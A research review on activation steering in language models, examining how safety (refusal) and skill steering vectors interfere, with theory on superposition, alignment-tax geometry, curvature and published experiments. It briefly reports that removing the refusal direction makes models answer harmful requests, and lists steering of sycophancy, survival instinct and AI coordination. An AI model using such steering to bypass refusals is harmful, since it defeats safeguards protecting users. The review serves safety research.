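# When safety and skill steering directions interfere inside a language model

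## Steering directions for safety and for skill, and what counts as interference

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. An operator adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, without changing the model's weights. Depending on the vector, the model may refuse more requests, flatter the user less or solve more mathematics problems. An operator who wants a model to be both safe and skilled might add two vectors at once, one for each purpose, but the two may interfere. Whether they do, and whether anyone can predict it, depends partly on how these vectors work and partly on how we define interference.

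### The residual stream and the steering formula

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector called an embedding, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now-standard description of that stack. Each layer takes a linear projection of a token's current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. The paper calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes it as a shared additive channel, and for simplicity leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply before each layer.

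The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions at each token. Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so some feature directions have to overlap.

Because layers communicate by addition, an outsider can join in by addition too. Steering replaces the residual stream h at some chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Every later layer then computes from the shifted stream. For two vectors the formula becomes h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂, a case of the weighted sum that Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, use to combine several vectors. At the point of injection the sum is exact. The layers above it are not linear, though, and nothing in the formula guarantees that two effects on behaviour will add up just because two vectors did.

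A raw value of the steering strength α means little outside one model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models towards refusal with vectors of length one, using a strength of 100 for Gemma 2 9B, 15 for Qwen 7B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) proposes dividing the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. A value of 0.1 then means that the added vector is one-tenth as long as a typical activation, in any model. Even on this scale, the same value can have different effects on different inputs because, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, plain addition doesn't adjust for how much of the behaviour the model was already going to show.

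### Mean-difference vectors and the refusal direction

The cheapest way to find v is to subtract averages. One collects examples that have some property and examples that lack it, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at one layer and token position, and computes

v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it).

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, CAA, that computes a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so subtracting their activations should cancel topic and wording and leave the behaviour. CAA requires no training, and producing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics card. It shifted the multiple-choice answers of Llama 2 chat models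 on behaviours such as corrigibility and refusal. Large multipliers degraded the model's free-form text, so the team capped the steering strength.

A safety direction is any direction whose addition makes a model safer in some measured sense, such as writing code with fewer vulnerabilities. The most studied is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a mean-difference vector at every layer and at several token positions just before the model's answer, then kept the vector that performed best on validation examples. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the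 direction from the residual stream made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Joad and colleagues computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 vectors increased refusals in much the same way, and the main difference was in how the refusals were worded.

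### Do skill directions exist?

It is less obvious that a skill should have a direction. The first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal, whereas a solution to a hard problem runs to hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the problem. It is unclear how applying the same steering vector to every problem would help.

Mean-difference vectors bear out the doubt. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, contrasted correct solutions by GPT-5.1 with a model's own solutions to the same 160 competition problems, then tested the resulting vector on 280 other problems from the same collection. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.9% in Qwen3-8B, stayed at 50.4% in Gemma 2 9B and fell from 48.6% to 46.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. A change of 2.5 points here is seven problems. The best internal method for each model gained between 0.7 and 3.2 points, and gains on this collection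 often failed to carry over to other competitions. (The contrast also mixes correctness with GPT-5.1's way of writing, which cannot have helped.)

Training the vectors gives a very different result. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector after each layer and froze all the original weights. They then trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and earns a reward for correct final answers. For comparison, they trained all the weights of the same models in the same way (full fine-tuning). The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) for models trained and tested on the same benchmark. The last column divides the gain from the vectors by the gain from full fine-tuning.

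| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 94% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 88% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 92% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 116% |
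| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 88% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 80% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 92% |

In the rows that start near zero, part of the gain probably comes from learning to format answers rather than from solving problems better. The reward counted an answer only if the model put it in a box, so a pretrained model that doesn't do this scores zero even if it can solve the problem. The Instruct model is a clearer test because it could already solve two-thirds of the school problems. With the vectors, it did as well as it did with full fine-tuning.

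Follow-up work from 2026 broadly agrees, though one result is lower. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) trained steering vectors totalling 100,352 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning. With correct answers as the reward, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 75.5% with the vectors and to 87.9% with full fine-tuning, so the vectors recovered about 70% of the gain. But both methods were trained and tested on the same 500 problems, and full fine-tuning has far more room to memorise them. On 4,500 problems outside the training set, the vectors raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%, a gain that memorisation cannot explain.

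*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding beyond mathematics. The researchers trained vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. Across mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, one vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. So skill directions exist in the practical sense that adding a fixed vector at several layers can raise a task score by a lot, but subtracting averages is a poor way to find them.

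A skill may not have a single steering direction, though. Cai, Cao and colleagues trained a series of vectors for science questions, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.5% accuracy with the first vector and 62.0% with the eighth. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tried something similar at single layers of a mathematics model, but neither of two perpendicular vectors matched the original. The task or the number of layers could explain the difference. Either way, anyone who measures the angle between a safety direction and a skill direction should specify which skill direction they used.

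### Adding a skill and eliciting one

A vector could raise a score by giving the model a new ability or by eliciting one it already had but was not using. The evidence strongly supports elicitation.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed over half the gap between the untrained model and full fine-tuning, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Since the word "To" contains no mathematics, this shows that the model could already solve more problems than its usual answers showed. Appending "Step" had a similar but weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors at earlier layers act in more complicated ways, so the choice of first word is not the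 whole mechanism.

Steering vectors can improve a skill that they are unlikely to encode. Han and colleagues took vectors for five personality traits, including openness and conscientiousness, and used a handful of coding examples to search for a good mixture. The mixture raised the coding score of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.1 to 72.3.

In the bias-only paper, Sinii and colleagues work from the assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network, and so read their table as evidence that reasoning skills pre-exist. The table supports that conclusion only if the assumption holds. The limits that Cai and colleagues found in their imitation experiments are better evidence. Fixed vectors worked when the teacher, the model being imitated, was close to the original model. They fell behind methods whose corrections vary with the input as the gap widened, and they collapsed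 with some teachers that had not come from reinforcement learning.

Elicitation suggests where interference might arise. If a skill vector works partly by changing how an answer opens, and refusal depends largely on how an answer opens, the two may interfere at the same few tokens. This is a guess, and testing it requires a model with both kinds of vector. The refusal direction comes from chat models, while many of the trained skill vectors come from pretrained models without chat training. Skill vectors do partly transfer between models. Vectors moved from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B to its chat version produced 74% of the gain from the chat model's own vectors. The figure was 55% between the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and vectors from the mathematics version made the Qwen chat model worse.

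### Side effects and interactions

Researchers use "interference" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A side effect is the change that one steering vector, used alone, makes to a property it was not meant to change. For example, we can measure a safety vector's side effect on a task by comparing the task score with and without the vector. Raj defines transfer between behaviours in this way, as the score on behaviour j while steering behaviour i, minus the unsteered score on j.

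An interaction is the gap between the effect of two vectors together and the sum of their separate effects. To measure it, the experimenter has to run four conditions, keeping each vector's strength the same throughout: neither vector, each alone, and both. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Condition (invented example) | Task score |
|---|---|
| Neither vector | 60 |
| Skill vector only | 70 |
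| Safety vector only | 57 |
| Both vectors | 63 |

Alone, the skill vector raises the score by 10 points, and the safety vector has a side effect of −3. If these effects added, using both vectors would give 60 + 10 − 3 = 67. The actual score is 63, so the interaction is −4. Someone who compared only the skill vector with both vectors would see a 7-point loss and could not tell how much of it came from the safety vector's side effect. Testing vectors one at a time can reveal side effects, but finding interactions requires testing them in pairs.

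Panickssery and colleagues published a real table with this layout, although it combines a steering vector with a written instruction that has the same aim. The score is the average probability that Llama 2 13B gives to the answer showing the behaviour. For refusal it was 0.78 with neither, 0.86 with the vector, 0.95 with the instruction and 0.92 with both. The additive prediction is 1.03, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the ceiling of the scale explains some of the interaction of −0.11. It doesn't explain all of it, because the combination scored lower than the instruction alone. The same arithmetic gives +0.11 for hallucination and −0.02 for survival instinct, which is close to plain addition.

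Those scores rest on 50 questions each, and interaction estimates are noisy. Even with 500 questions and accuracy around 60%, one score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. An interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is twice that, 4.4 points, which is larger than the size of the −4 interaction in the invented example. Asking the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces this error, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel.

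### Two numbers for safety

The task score measures skill but not safety. For refusal, the usual safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers in an unsafe way. A second measure, the false refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

The attack success rate means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible result. Joad and colleagues assembled 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. They then steered along each of their 11 directions. In most cases, refusals of harmful requests rose to between 90% and 100%, and refusals of harmless requests rose to about the same level. The share of prompts handled correctly started at 50% and ended between 47.5% and 53.5%, so steering made the models refuse more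 often without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The steering was strong and the test set contains an unusual number of borderline prompts, so the results would be less severe in everyday use.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it no longer writes coherent text. Arditi and colleagues score refusal by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and score harmfulness separately with a classifier model, since a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful. The false refusal rate does not detect incoherent text either, but the task score should.

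False refusals can also lower the task score, because a model that declines to solve an equation gets no marks for it. In the invented example, the safety vector's −3 could come entirely from a few refused problems, with the model's mathematics intact on the rest. Counting refusals among the task answers shows whether refusals or worse mathematics caused the drop.

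## What geometric theory predicts about safety and skill directions

Running four conditions for every pair of vectors takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict the result from the vectors alone, perhaps from the angle between them. Geometric theory gives some support for using the angle to predict side effects. For example, adding a safety vector that is perpendicular to a skill vector may leave the skill untouched. The theory gives much less support for using the angle to predict interactions, and simple algebra shows why.

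### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. When most features were absent from most examples, the networks stored extra features along overlapping directions, and a nonlinear step filtered out most of the resulting errors.

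In the best-known example, five features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the rest are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). A feature's reading is the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a push on one feature changes the readings of all the others. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes this interference, leaving only feature 1 with a nonzero reading.

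The filter works because features rarely occur together. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both present. Their directions add up to a vector that points at feature 2, which lies between them. The readout is 0.19 for features 1 and 3 and 0.62 for feature 2. The filter then removes both features that were present and leaves only feature 2, which was absent. Someone who adds two steering vectors also switches on two things at once, perhaps in a combination that was rare in training.

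Real models have far more room than this. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and its square averages 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Choosing the directions carefully can't make the overlaps much smaller once there are many features. The Welch bound implies that any million directions in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.0156 in size.

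But 0.016 is only a baseline for unrelated directions. The refusal vectors that Joad and colleagues computed overlap far more than that because they have something in common. A safety direction and a skill direction might also have something in common and overlap more than the baseline.

### Do clean neurons change the picture?

The part of this account that concerns neurons was disputed in late 2026. Neurons are the hidden units in a layer's MLP block, which expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated such neurons as a symptom of superposition.

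In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that most of these cases have more ordinary causes. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image model had made sense to researchers. When Cammarata retrained it with standard architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) have one main job. The essay offers this as a working hypothesis, but other work points the same way:

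- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned feature dictionaries that researchers had built to replace them.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They did still find some neurons with unrelated jobs.
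- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if all of this is right, directions in the residual stream still overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is distinct from neurons having mixed jobs, and can occur even if every neuron has exactly one. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, which is why Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. Single-job neurons would still write along 458,752 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions,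 so those directions can't all be perpendicular.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would still have to pass through the narrow residual stream, which creates accidental connections between unrelated features. The neuron findings may help people choose better steering vectors, but they don't remove the overlap.

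### What a given overlap costs

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) calculates how much skill a model should lose for a given gain in safety, based on the angle between the safety and skill directions. At a single layer, let v and c be unit vectors in the safety and skill directions, with an angle θ between them. (Young writes this angle as α, which is unrelated to the steering strength α.) Let δ be the total shift to the residual stream, whose length is at most the budget B. Young assumes that the gain in safety is the dot product ΔS = v·δ and that the change in skill is ΔC = c·δ.

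To find the most safety available for a given change in skill, split v into a part along c and a part perpendicular to it:

v = c cos θ + u sin θ

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to c. Taking the dot product of both sides with δ gives

ΔS = ΔC cos θ + (u·δ) sin θ.

The shift already has a component of size |ΔC| along c. By Pythagoras, its component along u can be at most √(B² − ΔC²), and using all of that gives Young's frontier:

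ΔS = ΔC cos θ + sin θ √(B² − ΔC²).

Suppose θ is 100°, so that safety and skill are slightly opposed. Using the whole budget for safety means setting δ = Bv, which raises safety by B and lowers skill by 0.17B. Tilting the shift until it is perpendicular to c leaves skill unchanged and still raises safety by 0.985B, 1.5% less than before. Null-space methods, which restrict a safety edit to directions that don't affect skills, rely on this tradeoff.

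The table gives the same two quantities for other angles, along with τ, which Young calls the tax rate. For one skill, τ is the squared cosine between v and c.

| Angle θ | Cosine | Tax rate τ | Skill change if the whole budget goes to safety | Safety gain with no skill change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | +B | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 100° | −0.17 | 0.03 | −0.17B | 0.985B |
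| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5B | 0.87B |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | −B | 0 |

At θ = 0, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and skill rise together. The unavoidable trade-off is at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young reverses this, describing the case θ = 0 as a trade-off that is "linear and unavoidable" and later calling angles near zero the hard regime, in which improving safety reduces skill almost one for one.

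Young's algebra is correct and even yields a "negative tax", in which a gain in skill helps safety. But τ is a square, so it loses the sign of the cosine. Angles of 60° and 120° have the same tax rate, even though a push towards safety helps the skill at 60° and harms it at 120°. Young's description would fit if v pointed towards danger instead of safety, and one of the paper's examples, a dangerous capability that shares its direction with a useful one, can be read that way. For steering, it is safer to treat τ as a measure of how strongly safety and skill are linked, and to report the cosine with its sign.

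### Many skills, and wider models

With several skills, τ becomes the squared length of v's projection onto the span of the skill directions. The most safety available without changing any skill is B√(1 − τ).

Small overlaps can add up. If 100 mutually perpendicular skills each have a cosine of −0.1 to the safety direction, each has a tax rate of only 1%. Together, though, they make τ equal to 1, so no shift can improve safety without changing some skill.

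Young splits τ into two parts. The irreducible part comes from overlaps that would remain in a model of any width because the tasks have something in common. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and emotions as manipulation. The packing part comes from unrelated features that overlap only because the model has a limited number of dimensions. If m unrelated skills point in random directions, the packing part averages m/d. Forty such skills in 4,096 dimensions would give a τ of about 0.01, which would lower the free safety gain by half a percent. Doubling the width would halve this τ.

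Young proposes testing this by measuring τ for each task across a family of models of different widths, but doesn't run the experiment. If τ fell as width grew, the overlap would be mostly packing, and if it leveled off above zero, some of the overlap would be irreducible. The paper shows that the theory fits several published results, including the finding that null-space training lowers scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks but by more in mathematics and coding. Young rightly doesn't count these results as evidence for the theory, since any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them.

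Scaling up a model doesn't shrink the packing part if the number of skills grows in proportion to the width, because m/d then stays constant. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep active on each token, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Neurons aren't skills, but this result hints that bigger models use much of their extra capacity.

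These predictions all concern side effects. Because ΔS and ΔC are dot products, the effect of adding two vectors together is the sum of their separate effects, whatever the angle between them. At 100°, adding both v and c gives 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 on safety and the same on skill. The predicted loss of 0.17 is the side effect each vector has on its own, so the interaction is zero. The theory assumes that effects add in this way, so it can't be used to test whether they do.

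### Why perpendicular vectors can interact

To find interactions, the score has to be able to curve. Let f(δ) be any score that varies smoothly with the shift δ, such as the log-probability of a correct answer. For small shifts,

f(δ) ≈ f(0) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope changes from place to place. Now put the four conditions into this formula, with a as the safety vector and b as the skill vector. The constant and the gradient terms cancel, as do the terms that contain only a or only b, which leaves

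f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(0) ≈ aᵀHb.

The right-hand side is the interaction. The ordinary dot product a·b doesn't appear in it, so a·b = 0 doesn't make it vanish.

Two perpendicular vectors can still interact if both overlap with a third direction. Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length one, each with a cosine of 0.5 to a direction r, and suppose the task score falls by 8 times the square of the total shift along r. Alone, either vector shifts the stream by 0.5 along r and lowers the score by 2 points. Together they shift it by 1 and lower the score by 8 points, while adding their separate effects would give a drop of 4. The interaction is therefore −4. If b had a cosine of −0.5 to r instead, the two shifts would cancel, the score would not change, and the interaction would be +4.

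Because aᵀHb contains each vector once, the interaction grows with the product of the two steering strengths. Halving both strengths in the example shrinks the interaction from −4 to −1, while the intended, first-order effects only halve. Weak steering should therefore be closer to additive than strong steering. Repeating the four conditions at half strength is an easy way to check this.

Zero cosine between a safety vector a and a skill vector b doesn't rule out a side effect either. To first order, adding a changes the task score by g·a, where g is the score's gradient. Adding b raises the score, but b needn't point along g, so a can be perpendicular to b and still point partly against g. This is a practical worry because Cai and colleagues trained eight mutually perpendicular science vectors, and a safety vector could be perpendicular to one of them and directly opposed to another. Young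 avoids this problem by defining c as the gradient, but most people who measure angles use steering vectors.

Experiments with perpendicular additions have mixed results. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular unit vector to a steering vector barely changed its effect on formality, politeness or sentiment. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. But *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports an effect after splitting a steering vector into a part along the target concept and a perpendicular part. Keeping more of the perpendicular part made the concept appear at a lower steering strength. A trained skill vector is much more like that perpendicular part than like a random direction, since both the skill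 vector and the perpendicular part come from the way a model represents real text.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a more extreme failure of addition in a real language model. He trained two vectors that each steered the model towards its own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task, as in the pentagon example. He also trained a single direction that steered towards a different task at each of four strengths. Because he optimised the vectors to behave this way, the experiments show that such pairs exist but not how common they are. They also show that adding two vectors is not guaranteed to add their effects.

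### Normalisation weakens both vectors

Layer normalisation also makes steering directions interact. In Llama and Qwen models, it rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Adding anything that lengthens the stream therefore shrinks its other components after rescaling.

If a vector of length 0.5 is added perpendicular to an activation of length 1, the result has length √1.25, or 1.118, by Pythagoras. Rescaling the result to length 1 reduces the added component to 0.5/1.118 = 0.447. If a second vector of length 0.5, perpendicular to both, is also added before rescaling, the total length is √1.5, or 1.225, and each added component becomes 0.5/1.225 = 0.408 after rescaling. Each vector therefore loses about 9% of its effective strength because of the other, even though they are perpendicular. The model's own activation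 also shrinks, from 1 to 0.816.

| Length of each added vector | Component when added alone | Component when both are added | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.0990 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.408 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.577 | 18% |

The second-order formula does not capture this loss, because for perpendicular vectors the aᵀHb term from rescaling is zero and the loss comes from terms of third order and above. The loss therefore fades even faster at low strength. While the vectors are short, halving both cuts the absolute loss to about an eighth. An operator can also correct for it by raising both strengths slightly, though that shrinks the model's own activation further.

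Dilution like this fits what *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found, that each trait became weaker as the number of combined steering vectors grew. But dilution can't fully explain the paper's results, because with four traits, most of its methods produced no trait expression or pushed it the wrong way, and rescaling can shrink a component but can't erase or reverse it.

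### Measured curvature

How much perpendicularity reduces second-order interaction depends on how evenly the score curves in different directions. If it curved equally in all directions, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix, aᵀHb would be a multiple of a·b, and perpendicular vectors would have no second-order interaction.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured the curvature and found it very uneven. They tested four behaviours at three layers in each of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for 36 cases. Their score was the log-probability of a chosen first word in the model's response, such as the "I" in "I can't help with that". The full matrix for a 4,096-dimensional stream has almost 17 million entries, so they estimated only its most and least curved directions. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest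 ranged from 50 to 3,727. These ratios are approximate, and one rose from 766 to 1,488 when they ran more estimation steps, but even the lowest is far from 1.

Azizi and colleagues call the most curved directions sharp. The 15 sharpest accounted for between 1% and 5% of the squared length of a typical mean-difference vector. They would account for about 0.4% of a random vector's, which may be why adding random vectors seems harmless.

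Two vectors can interact strongly even when only a few percent of their squared length lies along a sharp direction. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 along one sharp direction and 1 along every other, and two perpendicular vectors of length one each have 3% of their squared length on the sharp direction, with the same sign. Then aᵀHb is about 30, whereas two identical unit vectors that avoid the sharp direction would give only 1. In this case the cosine between the whole vectors is almost useless as a predictor, because the interaction depends on their small components along the sharp direction.

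We don't know whether real safety and skill vectors share sharp directions, but there is some reason to expect that they do. Azizi and colleagues argue that the sharp directions depend mainly on how the later layers amplify a disturbance, and much less on the behaviour under study. When they replaced the single target word with a larger set of words for the same behaviour, the new sharp directions still resembled the old ones, with an average cosine of 0.61, which random directions would not produce. But this test covered only one behaviour in one model, and a mathematics score might curve differently.

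The team then removed the 15 sharp directions from each steering vector. This had a large effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. The ordinary mean-difference vector was supposed to raise that rate but lowered it to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was 62% without steering, 24% to 52% with the ordinary vector, and 74% to 76% with the cleaned one. The cleaned vectors did better in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which also covered sentiment and honesty. Each figure comes from only 50 responses, but the gaps on refusal are too large to be noise.

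Reversing the vectors gives a better test of the second-order account, because it flips the sign of a first-order effect but not of the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ, where δ appears twice. The sharp part behaved like the curvature term. Adding it made both models refuse 95% to 97% of harmless prompts, and subtracting it made Llama refuse all 100 harmful ones, often by repeating the same sentence. The cleaned vector behaved like a first-order effect, strengthening refusal when added and weakening it when subtracted.

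Some of the study's other claims are less convincing. Azizi and colleagues call the sharp directions adversarial because steering along them gave the wrong behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs. But random vectors gave the wrong behaviour on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so many of those results are unremarkable. The researchers also attribute nearly all of the ordinary vector's disruption of Llama's output to its sharp part, which was 2.6% of the vector's squared length, because the sharp part disrupted the model as much as the whole vector did. But they had first stretched the sharp part to about six times its natural length. A fairer comparison is with the cleaned vector, which disrupted the model a quarter to a third as much as the ordinary one.

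How the vectors were built also mattered. In Qwen, the team's refusal vector had a cosine of 0.01 with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, although both were meant to produce refusals. Arditi's direction had about half as much of its squared length on the sharp directions as the team's vector did, and it reached 100% refusal without cleaning. So even if one safety vector is perpendicular to a skill vector, another built for the same purpose from slightly different examples may not be.

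The test closest to a skill measurement used 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a process in Linux. Unsteered Qwen refused 4% of them. The ordinary vector raised this to 16% and the cleaned one to 11%, so the sharp part accounted for some, but less than half, of the increase in refusals.

Azizi and colleagues steered with one vector at a time and did not compute aᵀHb. Their method could estimate it with little extra computation, and without the full matrix, by comparing the gradient of the task score after adding a small multiple of b to the stream with the gradient after subtracting it. Dividing the difference between the gradients by twice that multiple approximates Hb, and the dot product of Hb with a is the predicted interaction. The prediction would be reliable only at low strengths. Azizi and colleagues estimated curvature at a strength of 1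 but generated text at strengths of 3 and 5, where higher-order terms, including those from normalisation, may dominate.

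## Experiments that steer safety-related behaviour and measure skill

Theory alone can't predict how much skill a model will lose when an operator applies a safety vector. Experiments that steer a model towards or away from a safety-related behaviour have mostly found small losses on multiple-choice questions, but a much larger loss on mathematics problems that the model has to work through in writing.

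### Setting a skill budget

Raj built CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The behaviours were refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases. In many of these, steering makes the model less safe, but the results still show how such vectors affect skill.

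For each behaviour, Raj picked the layer where steering changed the model's answers most, without looking at skill. Raj then tried four strengths in each direction and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (how everyday situations are likely to continue). Raj set a maximum loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on every benchmark and kept the strength within that limit that changed the behaviour most. If no useful strength met the limit, Raj left the model unsteered.

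A measured loss of half a point on 1,500 questions could reflect a true loss of more than one point. Raj therefore resampled the questions 10,000 times to compute a 95% confidence interval for each change in accuracy, and required the lower end of the interval to stay within the allowed loss.

This rule is strict enough to reject a vector that does no net harm. Suppose a vector changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, fixing as many answers as it spoils. The change in accuracy is zero, with a standard error of √(0.04/1500), or 0.52 points, so the interval runs from −1.01 to +1.01 points. The vector narrowly fails the 1-point budget but easily passes the 3-point budget.

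Raj then repeated the tests on new questions, keeping each layer and steering strength fixed. A case passed if the behaviour still moved reliably in the intended direction and all three benchmarks met the lower-bound rule again.

| Permitted loss | Steered cases (of 56) | Survived the retest | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
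| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, 32 of the 56 cases ended up with no steering. The last column includes these cases, so it is the better guide for an operator who wants to know whether such a tight budget leaves any usable steering. Most of the gain comes from raising the budget from 1 point to 3, and raising it further to 5 adds little.

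The behavioural effects were stable. On average, a vector shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on new ones. Skill held up less well on the retest. At the 1-point skill budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Part of this failure is statistical, since Raj acknowledges that the confidence interval can be as wide as the budget itself, and some steering strengths probably passed the first time by luck.

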